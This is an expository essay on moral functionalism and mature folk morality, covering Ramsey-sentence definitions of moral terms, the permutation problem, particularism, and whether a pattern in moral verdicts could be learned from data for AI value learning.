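# Can Mature Folk Morality Be Recovered from Data about Human Moral Judgment?

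## What is mature folk morality, and why ask whether it can be learned from data?

Moral functionalism is a theory about the meaning of moral words such as "right", "wrong", "good" and "fair". It belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit developed it in the 1990s. They modeled it on an older theory about the mind, which holds that words like "belief" get their meaning from their role in folk psychology, the rough theory of how minds work that everyone picks up growing up. Jackson and Pettit propose that moral words get their meaning from their role in folk morality, the network of moral beliefs and habits of moral reasoning that ordinary people share. On this view, an act is right if it has whatever property plays the "right" role in that network.

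The view bears on a practical problem in artificial intelligence. If the meaning of "right" lies in a theory that people already have, and people give evidence of that theory whenever they judge, argue or make excuses, then a machine with enough of this evidence might work out the theory, and with it what "right" means. Whether it could depends a good deal on what the theory contains and which version of it is meant.

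### What folk morality contains

Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, sort the contents of folk morality into three kinds of clause. Input clauses go from a non-moral description to a moral verdict (killing is typically wrong). Internal role clauses link moral terms to one another (what is best is always permissible). Output clauses link moral judgment to motivation and action (people who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians). Any such claim is a platitude if competent users of moral words accept it or tacitly rely on it.

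Almost any example of an internal role clause is open to dispute. Some philosophers would say that people are obliged to do what is best, but others reply that this can be too demanding. Some think that nobody can judge an act obligatory without feeling at least somewhat motivated to do it, while others say only that people often do what they think they ought to do. These disputes don't trouble Jackson and Pettit, because arguing over which internal role clauses are correct presupposes that some are.

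Much of folk morality consists of links between moral terms, and between moral opinions and conduct, rather than verdicts on cases. Van Roojen (1995), reviewing an early paper by Jackson and Pettit, gives an example of the first kind of link: a fair outcome is, other things being equal, better than an unfair one. Someone who could label every act correctly, but saw no connection between fairness and goodness and didn't expect moral opinions to affect conduct, would have mastered only part of the theory. Jackson and Pettit think that children learn all of it together, as their parents point to examples of good and bad behaviour and the features that make them so, show what reactions such judgments call for, and give them a sense of how to reason with the words. This is already learning from examples, though the teaching is richer than a list of labelled acts.

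### The argument from debates over utilitarianism

Jackson and Pettit's main reason for thinking that these clauses fix what moral words mean is the way people argue about utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. Critics object that on this theory there is nothing wrong in itself with punishing a person known to be innocent, and that it leaves no room for the special claim of one's own children. These objections concern input clauses. Critics also object that the theory requires the best available act, however onerous, when surely one may sometimes do less. This objection concerns an internal role clause. Finally, they say that nobody could live up to a demand for complete impartiality, an objection to do with the output clauses.

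Utilitarians grant that their theory clashes with common sense at first sight. They answer that its implications turn out to be acceptable on careful reflection, or that the contrary intuitions can be explained away, for instance as products of evolution. If they succeeded on every count, Jackson and Pettit say, it would be "game over", because utilitarians would have nothing left to show. According to moral functionalism, this is because they would have shown that utilitarianism makes true the clauses that give moral words their meaning. Kantians and virtue theorists defend their theories in the same way, so the explanation covers them too.

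The argument is good, but weaker than "game over" suggests. A philosopher who thinks that moral words refer to something quite independent of folk morality can argue in the same way, treating people's considered intuitions as the best evidence about what the words refer to. On that view, a theory that passed every test would be very well supported but might still be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* mentions a related objection by Nick Zangwill: a person who dissented from the final consensus might disagree about morality without being confused about what the words mean. Jackson and Pettit reply that anyone who denies that the clauses fix the meanings has to say what else does. That is a fair demand, but it shifts the burden of proof without showing that the clauses fix the meanings.

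They remark in passing that experiments may show how popular utilitarianism is but will not establish whether it is true. This matters a great deal for a project that relies on data, because a poll of moral opinion, however large, records people's views at whatever point their reflection has reached.

### Why folk morality has to mature

Folk morality as it now stands is not fit to define anything. Jackson and Pettit expect that it contains attitudes that people will rightly reject, and that it contradicts itself in places. Their example is the trolley problem, a family of stories about whether it is permissible to kill one person to save several others from a runaway trolley. People's first answers to the different versions are often, as Jackson and Pettit put it, "at war with each other".

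Inconsistency is a serious problem for a theory meant to fix what words refer to, because nothing can satisfy contradictory requirements. Robinson argues in *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan* that a philosopher who attributes an inconsistent theory to ordinary people must conclude that their moral talk refers to nothing. (The "Canberra Plan" is a nickname for the strategy of defining a term by its role in a folk theory.) It will often seem more sensible to remove the contradictions first.

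Jackson defines moral words through a later and better version of folk morality in the 1998 book *From Metaphysics to Ethics*. Mature folk morality is where folk morality will end up after debate and critical reflection, or where it would end up if people kept at it consistently and did not die out too soon. Jackson calls it "the best we will do by way of making good sense" of the conflicting intuitions that people now have. Because the definition includes where folk morality would end up, it applies even if nobody ever reaches that point, and the process may never finish.

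The process starts from tenets that people already share. In one of Jackson's examples, someone decides to testify on Jones's behalf, reasoning that not doing so would betray a friendship. The tenet about friendship settles the matter because the audience accepts it too. Jackson thinks sensible moral discussion would be impossible without such benchmarks. The benchmarks can change as discussion goes on.

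Jackson bases his account of how they should change on the American political philosopher John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, the state people reach when they have adjusted their general principles and their particular judgments until the two fit. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, one begins with considered judgments, which a person makes when reasonably well informed, not frightened or upset, and with nothing to gain or lose from the answer, and then looks for principles that would account for them. A person might be sure that it is wrong to punish the innocent and also find it plausible that one should always do whatever is best for everyone. These beliefs conflict in a case where punishing an innocent man would be best for everyone. The principle may then need an exception, or the person may, after hearing the arguments, give up the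 judgment about that case.

How much a person's moral views may change depends on the version of the method. In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person makes only minor corrections to their initial opinions. Rawls preferred wide reflective equilibrium, in which they consider every principle they might plausibly adopt, the arguments for each, and any relevant background theory, including psychology and economics. This may change their whole moral outlook. Rawls doubted that anyone could fully reach wide reflective equilibrium.

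For folk morality to mature, people must adjust their moral convictions to each other's as well as reconcile their own. A person with two conflicting convictions can decide which to keep, but a community can resolve such a conflict only if its members decide alike. Jackson hopes and believes that they would.

### Three readings of "folk theory"

In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow set out three ways to interpret the idea of a theory that ordinary people share, and a researcher would need a different kind of data for each.

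On the simplest reading, folk morality is the set of claims about morality that people explicitly believe or would agree to. The natural way to measure it is with a questionnaire in which people agree or disagree with general statements, such as "It is wrong to break a promise". But people affirm many things that play little part in how they use moral words. Robinson notes that what people say about a subject when asked includes bits of religion, popular philosophy and popular science, and there is no obvious way to filter these out of questionnaire answers.

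Elliott and Isserow think it better to treat folk morality as something people believe only tacitly, as speakers grasp grammar without being able to state its rules. The principles might be complicated, and might even conflict with what people are inclined to say. The evidence would then have to come from when people apply a moral word, when they withhold it, and what they infer from it. Robinson calls this a job "fit for an army of ethno- and psycholinguists". Philosophers usually ask instead for judgments about invented cases chosen to isolate the point at issue. That takes far less work, but the people questioned may be drawing on a half-remembered theory rather than the tacit understanding the case was meant to bring out.

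They seem to prefer treating folk morality as an abstraction: the set of principles that best explains how people, on average, are disposed to act and to think about morality. No individual need believe all of these principles, even tacitly. This reading requires judgments and behaviour from very many people and a model that fits them, so it is the closest to ordinary machine learning. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) presents *Delphi*, a system that learned bottom-up in this way from a large collection of everyday moral judgments. But if people are divided on a question, the principles that best explain the average may describe a compromise that hardly anyone accepts.

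Elliott and Isserow list mature folk morality as an option alongside these three. Questionnaires, records of usage and fitted models are not direct evidence about it, because they all concern what people think when the data are collected. At most, they supply the material that people would reflect on.

### Value learning

In AI research, value learning means having a system infer what to aim at from evidence about people, instead of having programmers specify the aim by hand. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) gives the usual reason for it, which is that human values are too complex to program directly. Philosophers cannot agree on how to paraphrase "happiness" in words, let alone in code. When a task is too complex to program, as playing Go well was, engineers build a machine that learns it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers supply a reward and the system learns how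 to behave to obtain it. Inverse reinforcement learning, one technique for learning values, instead has the system infer what people find rewarding from how they behave. Petersen also borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine has the goal of realizing whatever values someone has described in a sealed envelope. The machine's goal stays the same while it learns what that goal amounts to.

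Mature folk morality could be the contents of such an envelope. The instruction "Do what is right, in the sense that mature folk morality would give to the word" is fixed, though nobody yet knows its full content. Petersen moves toward this idea by suggesting that a machine could start from many simple judgments of right and wrong and look for the theory that best unifies them, as in wide reflective equilibrium. The idea has a precedent among people who worry about advanced AI. LessWrong's *Metaethics*, a reference page on a site that hosted much early discussion of AI alignment, places the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's view closest to Jackson's moral functionalism. Yudkowsky also proposed that an AI should act on people's extrapolated volition, which is roughly what they would want if they knew more and had thought further.

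Whether mature folk morality can be recovered from data, and whether it is worth recovering, depends on four questions. The first is whether there is only one such theory. Jackson and Pettit concede that reflection might leave people with several, each consistent and all alike in many ways, but different enough that "right" would not mean quite the same thing in each.

Another question is whether the theory is determinate, meaning that its definition settles a single answer for the cases that matter. It could be indeterminate even if everyone ends up agreeing, because people might have agreed on something else had they heard the arguments in a different order or held them to different standards. Jackson admits, in a passage Robinson quotes, that what critical reflection comes to in detail "is a matter of considerable debate".

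Suppose mature folk morality is a single, determinate theory. To learn it from data, a learner would have to recover the principles behind people's present judgments, including the mistaken ones, and work out how further argument would change those principles. Success at one task does not guarantee success at the other.

Finding the theory would not settle whether an AI should follow it. Elliott and Isserow stress that one can accept this account of what moral words mean and still disagree with parts of folk morality. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky does not expect all possible minds to find the truths of human morality compelling, so an AI might learn exactly what people mean by "right" and still have no inclination to do it.

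## How can a body of platitudes define the word "right"?

A definition of "right" drawn from folk morality looks circular, because the clauses that are supposed to define it also use "wrong", "good" and "fair", whose own definitions would use "right". Jackson and Pettit avoid the circle with a method that began in the philosophy of science. Frank Ramsey devised it in the 1920s, Rudolf Carnap developed it, and in 1970 David Lewis turned it into a way of defining all of a theory's special terms at once.

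Lewis later illustrated the method with a detective story. A detective tells the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that X was once Body's partner, that Y and Z met the week before, and so on. Nobody has told the guests what "X" means, but they can follow the story and look for three people who fit it.

### From clauses to a definition

The theorist begins by joining all the clauses of folk morality into one long sentence. A very short folk morality might be "killing is typically wrong, and nothing is both right and wrong, and people who believe that an act is right tend to do it". The theorist treats the moral words as names of properties, so "killing is typically wrong" becomes "killing typically has the property of wrongness". Jackson and Pettit write the whole sentence as T(M₁, …, Mₙ), where M₁ to Mₙ are its moral terms.

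The theorist then replaces each moral term with a variable, using the same variable each time the term occurs. The short example becomes "killing typically has x₂, and nothing has both x₁ and x₂, and people who believe that an act has x₁ tend to do it." This is neither true nor false, because x₁ and x₂ don't yet stand for anything. Adding "there are properties x₁ and x₂ such that" at the front turns it into a claim about the world. That claim is the theory's Ramsey sentence, and its general form is (∃x₁) … (∃xₙ) T(x₁, …, xₙ), where ∃ means "there is". It contains no moral words, and it is true only if some properties are related to each other, and to killing, belief and action, in the way folk morality describes.

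From here it is a short step to Jackson and Pettit's definition:

y is right if and only if (∃x₁) … (∃xₙ) [y has xᵢ & T(x₁, …, xₙ)]

Here xᵢ is the variable that replaced "rightness". In words, y is right if and only if there are properties x₁ to xₙ that together make the theory true, and y has xᵢ. Choosing a different variable defines "wrong", "good" and the other moral words in the same way. The definitions are not circular because none of them depends on another moral word being defined first.

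### A toy folk morality

The real theory would be enormous, and probably no set of properties would satisfy every clause, so Robinson describes moral properties, on this view, as the best "near-enough" satisfiers of their roles. An invented example illustrates this with "right" and "wrong", which apply to acts, and "good", which applies to outcomes. Each clause has a numerical weight for how much it matters to the meaning of the words. Jackson and Pettit do not assign weights, and the example uses them only to make "near enough" precise.

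There are two candidate sets of properties. In the happiness set, an act is right if it produces at least as much happiness, on balance, as any alternative, and wrong otherwise. In the rules set, an act is right if it breaks none of a short list of rules against killing, stealing and breaking promises, and wrong otherwise. In both, an outcome is good to the extent that its happiness outweighs its suffering.

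| Clause | Kind | Weight | Happiness set | Rules set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a bystander to save five other people is wrong | input | 6 | false | true |
| Other things being equal, more suffering makes an outcome less good | input | 5 | true | true |
| No act is both right and wrong | internal role | 5 | true | true |
| The act with the best outcome is always right | internal role | 3 | true | false |
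| People who believe that an act is wrong tend not to do it | output | 1 | false | true |
| Score out of 20 | | | 13 | 17 |

Killing the bystander leaves more people alive and presumably produces more happiness, so it is right in the happiness set. It is wrong in the rules set even though it has the best outcome, so the rules set makes the best-outcome clause false. The output clause counts against the happiness set because people often knowingly do things that will produce less happiness than something else they could do, such as spending an evening at the cinema. The belief that an act would be theft deters most people more than the belief that it would produce less happiness.

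The rules set scores 17 and the happiness set scores 13, so in this toy language "wrong" applies to killing the bystander. Doubling the weight of the best-outcome clause from 3 to 6 raises the happiness set's score to 16 and the total to 23, but the rules set still scores higher, at 17.

The result depends on what score counts as near enough. If the threshold is nine-tenths of the total, neither set qualifies under either weighting, and nothing is right or wrong. If it is two-thirds, only the rules set qualifies under the first weighting, but both sets qualify under the second. One could always accept the set with the highest score, but then a single point settles whether one may kill a bystander. One could instead require a clear lead. "Wrong" would then have no settled application to killing the bystander, but it would still apply to killing someone for their wallet, since the two sets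 agree about that.

The result also depends on which candidates the theorist thinks of, although the formula covers all properties, not just the ones someone has tried. Suppose we keep the rules set but change what makes an outcome good, so that any outcome in which the agent breaks a rule ranks below every outcome in which the agent breaks none. Killing the bystander no longer has the best outcome. As long as the agent always has some option that breaks no rule, the new set makes all five clauses true. Some moral philosophers defend rankings of this kind. But a set with an extra rule against lying would also make all five clauses true, because none of them mentions lying. A real folk morality has clauses about lying, but it won't cover everything either.

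Jackson and Pettit are confident that some properties come close enough to filling the moral roles. They argue that moral language helps people settle competing claims and live together, and that this would be odd if moral terms referred to nothing. They acknowledge that a philosopher could write a very strict output clause, on which merely believing that an act has the property guarantees wanting to do it, and then argue that no property meets it, so nothing is right. J. L. Mackie argued in a 1977 book, partly from such demanding specifications, that all moral claims are false. But he devoted the second half of the book to moral questions, which Jackson and Pettit take as a sign that he too assumed some properties were close enough to the roles to be worth discussing.

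They recommend relaxing a clause when nothing fits it. When physicists found that atoms could be split, people stopped requiring atoms to be unsplittable but still believed in them. The comparison supports them on whether anything is right, but it helps less with what "right" refers to. There was only one plausible candidate for what people had been calling atoms, but there are several for what they call right, and relaxing a clause to admit one may also admit its rivals.

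### The role and the property that fills it

The rightness role is different from the property that fills it, just as being "X" in the detective's story is different from being the particular guest who turns out to fit. Jackson and Pettit make a similar point about "poisonous". Two people can disagree about which substances are poisonous only if they agree on what it takes to be poisonous. They know what it takes from understanding the word, but they need chemistry to find out which substances qualify.

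In the same way, the definition of "right" is meant to be a priori, or knowable by reflecting on what the word means, but we have to find out which property fills the role. Jackson and Pettit describe debates between moral theories as attempts to find occupants for the roles, and whether there are any depends on whether the Ramsey sentence for mature folk morality is true. Someone could therefore accept moral functionalism and deny that anything is right. Similarly, in the theory of mind on which they modelled it, defining pain by its role does not settle whether a brain state fills that role.

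The distinction is less clear in ethics than it is with poisons, because moral input clauses already do much to identify the property. In the toy example, the clause about the bystander nearly rules out the happiness set. If mature folk morality included a verdict on every kind of act, then once we had found out which theory is the mature one, there would be almost nothing left to discover about what rightness is. Competence with the word "right" is not enough to identify that theory, since a competent speaker might know a priori that right acts have whatever property fills a certain place in mature folk morality and still have little idea what mature folk morality contains.

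### Why moral differences need non-moral differences

Nearly all philosophers agree that the moral supervenes on the non-moral, which means that two acts cannot differ morally unless they differ in some non-moral way. Jackson and Pettit observe that if one act ought to be punished and another ought not, there must be a difference between them that we can describe without moral words. They regard this as a necessary truth that we can know by reflection. The corresponding claim about the mind, that there is no mental difference without a physical one, is at best something we learn from evidence.

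Their definition is meant to explain why. No moral terms appear to the right of "if and only if", so whether an act is right follows from facts, stated in non-moral terms, about which properties make the theory true and whether the act has the one in the rightness place. In the toy example, if two acts produce the same amount of happiness and break the same rules, one cannot be right and the other wrong.

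The toy example works neatly because all the candidates are ordinary non-moral properties. The philosopher G. E. Moore held that goodness is a simple property that no non-moral description can capture. Jackson and Pettit think a follower of Moore would be mistaken to accept the formula and propose that a property of this kind fills the rightness place, because the formula itself describes the property without moral words, as the one that fills a certain role.

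That reply seems too quick. The guests can speak of "X" without knowing anything about who X is, and one can likewise describe a property by its role without specifying its nature. If a property of Moore's sort filled the role, the form of the definition would not rule out two acts being alike in happiness, promises and every other ordinary respect while only one of them had the property. Jackson and Pettit argue separately that there is no reason to believe that anything has such properties, and no good account of how we would know which acts have them or how our words came to refer to them. Their explanation of supervenience needs those arguments as well as the definition.

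Another route is to include supervenience among the theory's platitudes, as Michael Smith did in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Nothing could then fill the moral roles perfectly without satisfying it. This gives the right result even against Moore, but it assumes supervenience instead of explaining it.

### The permutation problem

*The Moral Problem* also raises a well-known objection to definitions of this type, which Smith called the permutation problem. His main example was colour. It is a platitude that orange lies between red and yellow, and that red things look red to normal observers in good light, as orange things look orange and yellow things yellow. If we replace the colour words with variables, including the ones after "look", we can swap red and yellow and every platitude will still be true. So if these platitudes were all there was to the meaning of "red", nothing would make it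 the word for red rather than yellow. Smith argued that moral terms might have the same problem, because so many of the platitudes about them relate them to one another.

A three-clause theory of "good" and "bad" shows how platitudes could fail to distinguish the words they define. Its clauses are that nothing is both good and bad, that preventing something good is bad, and that preventing something bad is good. Suppose all three are true when "good" refers to property P and "bad" refers to property Q. They are also true when "good" refers to Q and "bad" refers to P, because swapping the two words gives back the same three clauses.

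If we take Jackson and Pettit's formula literally, the tie becomes a contradiction. The formula counts a thing as good if some set of properties makes the theory true and the thing has the property in the "good" place. P and Q can each fill the "good" place, and each can fill the "bad" place, so anything with either property is both good and bad. Saving a life would be both, contrary to the theory's first clause. Lewis's 1970 version avoids this by requiring that only one set of properties fit. If several do, the terms have no reference. Robinson likewise says the terms refer to the members of the unique set that fits near enough, "if there is one".

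The natural reply is that folk morality contains more than internal role clauses. It also contains input clauses, and one of Jackson and Pettit's examples, "inflicting suffering is bad", rules out the swap, which would require inflicting suffering to be good. The output clause that people tend to pursue what they believe is good and avoid what they believe is bad also rules it out. The method leaves words like "suffering", "pursue" and "avoid" in place, so these clauses tie the network to things outside it. The reply succeeds against a wholesale exchange of good for bad, or right for wrong.

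The definition succeeds only if its clauses are free of moral words, and many familiar ones are not. "Murder is wrong" is no help if murder means wrongful killing, and "one may harm people only when they deserve it" relies on the idea of desert. Jackson and Pettit use hedges like "typically", so that killing is typically wrong and telling the truth is very often what one ought to do. This keeps moral vocabulary out, but many properties are typical of killings, so the clause about killing does not by itself single out wrongness. Some moral terms also have few direct ties to non-moral ones. "Fair" gets much of its meaning from its links to "good", "deserved" and "entitled", and fixing what "good" refers to narrows down what "fair" refers to without fully determining it.

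How much the reply achieves depends on how much moral content belongs to the meaning of the words. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, recalls assuming in 1994 that moral views are, as a conceptual truth, about people flourishing or being treated with equal concern and respect. But Smith thought this content was too vague to favor either utilitarianism or its best-known rivals. If that is all the input clauses contribute, they will stop "right" and "wrong" from changing places but will not settle the choice between the happiness set and the rules set. Jackson and Pettit can do better, because they allow much more detailed input clauses into the meaning. But then, if two people would end up with different detailed clauses, some of their disagreements may be merely verbal.

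### Looking back at *The Moral Problem*

In a 2024 essay for a journal issue marking thirty years since the book, Smith does not return to the permutation problem, but does give folk concepts less authority than the book did. In 1994 Smith held that philosophers who offered a different analysis of moral concepts must be wrong about concepts they used. Smith now allows that folk moral thinking may be "more diverse than I imagined", and asks instead which concepts are available to anyone who understands the basic structure of the world.

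Smith's own analysis in the book was that rightness is, roughly, the feature we would want acts to have if we were fully rational. This makes morality objective only if all fully rational people would want the same things, and Smith expected moral argument to lead them to agree. Smith now thinks the argument for this agreement failed. Two excellent philosophers, whom Smith calls Shinger and Shcanlon, might each reach reflective equilibrium, Shinger as a utilitarian and Shcanlon as a contractualist, who judges acts by principles that people could agree on. To decide which of them reasoned ideally, we would have to know whose starting points were credible. We can't check those starting points against the moral facts, because the agreement of ideal reasoners was supposed to show that there are such facts.

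Smith replaces this argument with one about agents, beings that act on their beliefs and desires. Some are better at being agents than others, and an ideal agent would do what it has reason to do in any circumstances, and not by luck. Other people, or the agent's own later self, could easily interfere with that. Smith concludes that ideal agents would want everyone to have the capacities that agency requires, and would want not to interfere with anyone's use of them. This gives all agents reasons to help and not to interfere, whatever platitudes their community accepts. Smith concedes that the content and relative weight of these reasons are extremely vague, and suggests that communities might have to agree on rules to make them definite.

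Lewis proposed that some features of the world are "reference magnets", which words tend to pick out when their use doesn't settle what they refer to. This may offer a way to choose between sets of properties that fit the platitudes about equally well. If the features Smith describes were magnets for moral words, folk concepts would be less free to vary than they seem. Smith is tempted by this idea but does not endorse it.

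In the same issue, *A Correction to the Key Thought* (Jackson, 2024) tests the 1994 analysis on a single case. Jane Doe is treating John Doe for a serious but not life-threatening disease. One of drugs A and C would cure him and the other would kill him, and as far as she can tell, each is equally likely to kill him. Drug B would very probably cure him partially. A is in fact the cure, but Jane can't find this out in time. Jackson thinks that she ought to give B. But full rationality, as Smith defined it, includes having all the relevant true beliefs, and if Jane had those, she would want to give A.

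Some philosophers say that Jane ought to give drug A, even though she can't know that she ought to. Jackson argues that this answer creates a different difficulty for Smith. A conscientious doctor would give B because she believed it was right. On Smith's analysis, that would mean believing that she would want to give B if she were fully rational, yet B is the one drug she knows she would not want to give if she had all the facts. Others distinguish two senses of "ought", one for each answer. Jackson rejects this distinction because people who disagree about what Jane ought to do are disagreeing about ethics, not about how to use a word. He proposes dropping Smith's requirement of full information.

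The case illustrates the method, since Jackson tests the analysis against both a verdict and a link between belief and action. He adds that what one ought to do depends partly on its connection to desire, "but on much else besides". A network of many clauses can accommodate this more easily than an analysis built around a single idea. However, people who have thought carefully about the case, and who all know how to use the word "ought", still give three different answers.

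Philosophers are unsure about nearly all of Smith's platitudes. This is puzzling if platitudes fix what moral words mean, because a platitude sounds like something that every competent speaker would find obvious. In *Platitudes and Opacity*, Eriksson and Francén (2024) want to explain the uncertainty that remains when all the other facts are in. For example, someone may know that an object has four legs, a seat and a back ten centimetres high, and still wonder whether it is a chair or a stool. Eriksson and Francén set aside easier cases, such as a blindfolded person who doesn't know whether the thing under them is a chair because they can't tell whether it has a back.

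People may be able to use a word competently without knowing what defines it. Some words may work like "water", which people used competently for centuries before anyone knew that water is H₂O. Another explanation comes from Smith's account of concepts, on which acquiring a concept means acquiring dispositions to judge and infer in certain ways. The platitudes describe those dispositions. People can have the dispositions without being able to describe them, so they have to consider many real and imagined cases to find out what they are disposed to say. Distractions or wishful thinking may distort their answers.

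If that were the whole explanation, enough careful questioning would eventually reveal the clauses. It could also show that some supposed platitudes were never platitudes. Smith's list included the claim that when one person calls an act right and another denies it, at most one of them is correct. Eriksson and Francén cite experiments, published in 2011 by Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues, in which participants were less inclined to accept this claim when they imagined the disagreement was between people from radically different cultures. This matters more for moral functionalism than one mistaken verdict would, because a theory without that claim might be a theory of something much less objective.

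The remaining explanation is that the concept is indeterminate. Nobody has ever needed to decide whether a floating seat is a chair, so competent speakers may have no settled disposition to call it one or not. They usually experience this as not knowing the answer, because they assume that there is one. Eriksson and Francén suspect that many philosophical concepts are like this, and that philosophers who hit such a case often sharpen the concept to suit their wider theory and think they have discovered something. If folk morality has gaps of this kind, reflection would fill them by adding new clauses rather than uncovering ones that people had tacitly accepted all along, and people with different theories might add different clauses.

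## Can a pattern in moral verdicts be learned from a finite set of examples?

Nobody has written down all the input clauses of folk morality, which lead from a non-moral description of an act to a verdict on it, but people seem to follow them. A learner might therefore recover the clauses from people's verdicts, much as a linguist works out a grammar from the sentences that speakers accept and reject. This will work only if the verdicts form a pattern that the learner can learn from some cases and apply to others.

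*Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith 2000) gives an example of how verdicts depend on non-moral facts. We hear that someone broke a promise, and we judge the act wrong. Then we hear that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and we change our minds. Later we hear that many more people died as a result, and we return to our first verdict.

Moral particularists, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the best known, accept that verdicts depend on facts like these but doubt that general principles describe how. Jackson, Pettit and Smith take particularists to hold that there is "no codifiable pattern" connecting the descriptive facts with the verdicts (quoted in Dabbagh 2006, *Moral Reasons*).

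### The argument from learning

Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that if there were no pattern, we could not have learned moral words. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out their reasoning in order to criticize it. In outline, it goes like this:

1. People learn moral words from a finite number of examples.
2. Having learned them, people can apply them correctly to new cases.
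3. The best explanation is that the cases a word applies to have something in common, which learners have latched on to.
4. Moral words apply to acts because of what the acts are like in non-moral respects.
5. So the cases share a pattern that one could in principle describe in non-moral terms, though it may be enormously complex.

The pattern can be more complicated than a single shared feature. Wittgenstein held that games have nothing in common except a network of overlapping similarities. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that all games would still share the property of having one or another of the features that make up the network. Someone who can tell whether an unfamiliar activity is a game must have learned this more complicated pattern.

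They support the fourth premise by pointing to how people argue. Defenders of abortion have to explain why they oppose infanticide, and people who object to contraception as unnatural have to explain why they don't object to spectacles. If wrong acts shared no pattern that could be described in non-moral terms, it would be incredible that people apply the word "wrong" so consistently to those acts and no others.

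Supervenience alone does not show that moral verdicts follow a learnable pattern. It guarantees that a complete list of possible acts, each described in full non-moral detail, would settle which are wrong. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), particularists and generalists agree that such a list is not a set of moral principles, because it is full of irrelevant detail and explains nothing. It would also be useless to a learner, who will never see all of it. The premises about learning therefore have to show that there is a pattern shorter than the list.

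### The particularist reply

John McDowell, whose work inspired many particularists, denies that competence requires a pattern of this kind. However many wrong acts we list, their non-moral descriptions may give us no way to group just those acts together. To apply "wrong" to new cases, we have to see acts as competent users of the word do, which means sharing their interests and their sense of what is outrageous or forgivable. In Tsu's example, a grown man puts on colourful costumes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer might recognize this as filial piety. An outsider could watch several such performances, notice what they have in common, and still not understand why they count as piety.

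Dancy holds that an act can become wrong in very many ways, and that there need be no way of capturing them all at once. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), he argues that learning moral concepts from instances does not require similarities that only a believer in principles could accept. According to Tsu, Dancy appeals to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work on prototypes. People take longer to recognize that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, which suggests that they have learned what typical birds are like rather than a feature that all birds share. Tsu adds the example of "jade", a word that people apply consistently to two minerals that differ in structure and chemistry.

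These examples cast doubt on the third premise, but they don't show that a machine would have nothing to learn. A rule that counts an animal as a bird if it is similar enough to a typical bird is still a rule. So is "jadeite or nephrite", which is also short. McDowell's point is harder to answer because it concerns what makes two acts similar enough. Tsu likewise argues that the demand to treat similar acts alike is empty until someone specifies a measure of similarity, and that Jackson, Pettit and Smith have not specified one.

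The weaker version of McDowell's view holds only that the meaning of "wrong" does not include a non-moral pattern. Somebody who already knew which acts were wrong might still discover one by studying them. The stronger version holds that there is no such pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that reflection on moral concepts alone would not seem enough to settle whether the stronger version is true. The weaker version need not worry anyone who wants to learn from data, because people who have the concept supply the verdicts and the machine only has to extend them to new cases.

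### How much 300 verdicts leave open

Suppose ten yes-or-no questions cover everything about an act that could matter morally, such as whether anyone dies and whether the agent breaks a promise. The possible combinations of answers give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of act. A verdict rule labels each kind as wrong or not wrong, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules.

Now suppose that people agree about 300 of these kinds. Each of the other 724 could still be either wrong or not wrong, so 2⁷²⁴ rules fit all the data, a number with 218 digits. For any kind of act that nobody has judged, exactly half of these rules make it wrong. So without some further assumption, the 300 verdicts give us no reason to think that it is wrong or that it isn't.

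Nearly all of the 2¹⁰²⁴ rules are so irregular that the shortest way to write them down is about as long as the full table of verdicts. If morality were a rule like this, it would have no pattern, and the only way to learn it would be to memorize the table. With fifty questions instead of ten, the table would have more than a quadrillion entries, so nobody could memorize it. If people can judge new cases reliably, their verdicts must have a much shorter description, and to this extent Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right. But the shortest description might still be very long, and it might be mostly about how people react and only partly about the acts.

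### Adding up the features

There are far fewer possible patterns if we assume that a verdict depends on a weighted sum of an act's features. Each feature has a fixed weight, positive if it counts toward the act being wrong and negative if it counts against. An act is wrong if the weights of its features add up to more than a threshold.

A standard counting argument shows that fewer than 2⁸⁰ of the 2¹⁰²⁴ rules have this form. Suppose researchers choose the 300 kinds of act at random and find a weighted-sum rule that fits every verdict. The chance that this rule is wrong about a fifth or more of the 1,024 kinds is then less than 5 percent. This is a worst-case figure, and the rule would usually do much better.

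The guarantee holds whether or not the true rule is a weighted sum. If the verdicts followed no pattern, it would be almost impossible for any weighted-sum rule to fit 300 of them, so a perfect fit would be good evidence of a pattern and could to that extent justify the assumption. But real judges disagree, real cases are not a random sample, and researchers have to decide which ten questions to ask. The guarantee also doesn't cover acts that differ in a way the ten questions leave out.

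Some ordinary verdicts don't fit a weighted sum. Suppose a parent has cake for Ann and Ben. It is fine to give cake to both children or to neither, but unfair to give it to only one. Let a be the weight of giving cake to Ann and b the weight of giving it to Ben, and let an act be unfair when its total weight is greater than a threshold t. Giving cake to neither has a total weight of zero and is fine, so t cannot be less than zero. Giving it to only one child is unfair, so a and b must each be greater than t. But then a + b is also greater than t, so the weighted sum wrongly makes it unfair to give cake to both.

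One remedy is to add a weight for each pair of features. Ten features make 45 pairs, so there would be 55 weights instead of 10. The guarantee then becomes worthless, since a rule that fits all 300 verdicts could be wrong about half of the 1,024 kinds. A better remedy is to add the question "Do the children get the same?" It contains no moral words, but only somebody with a grasp of fairness would be likely to think of asking it, which McDowell could fairly say was his point.

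Dancy's more general objection to fixed weights is that the same fact can count differently in different settings. For example, the fact that a remark is funny may be a reason to make it in one setting, a reason against making it in another, and no reason at all in a third. Defenders of principles reply that these shifts may follow rules. Particularists deny that any finite formula describes how reasons combine into a verdict, but Selim Berker argues that without such a formula, it is hard to understand what it means for something to "count in favour" of an act. If Berker is right, reasons must combine in some orderly way, though not necessarily by addition.

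### Where the assumption could come from

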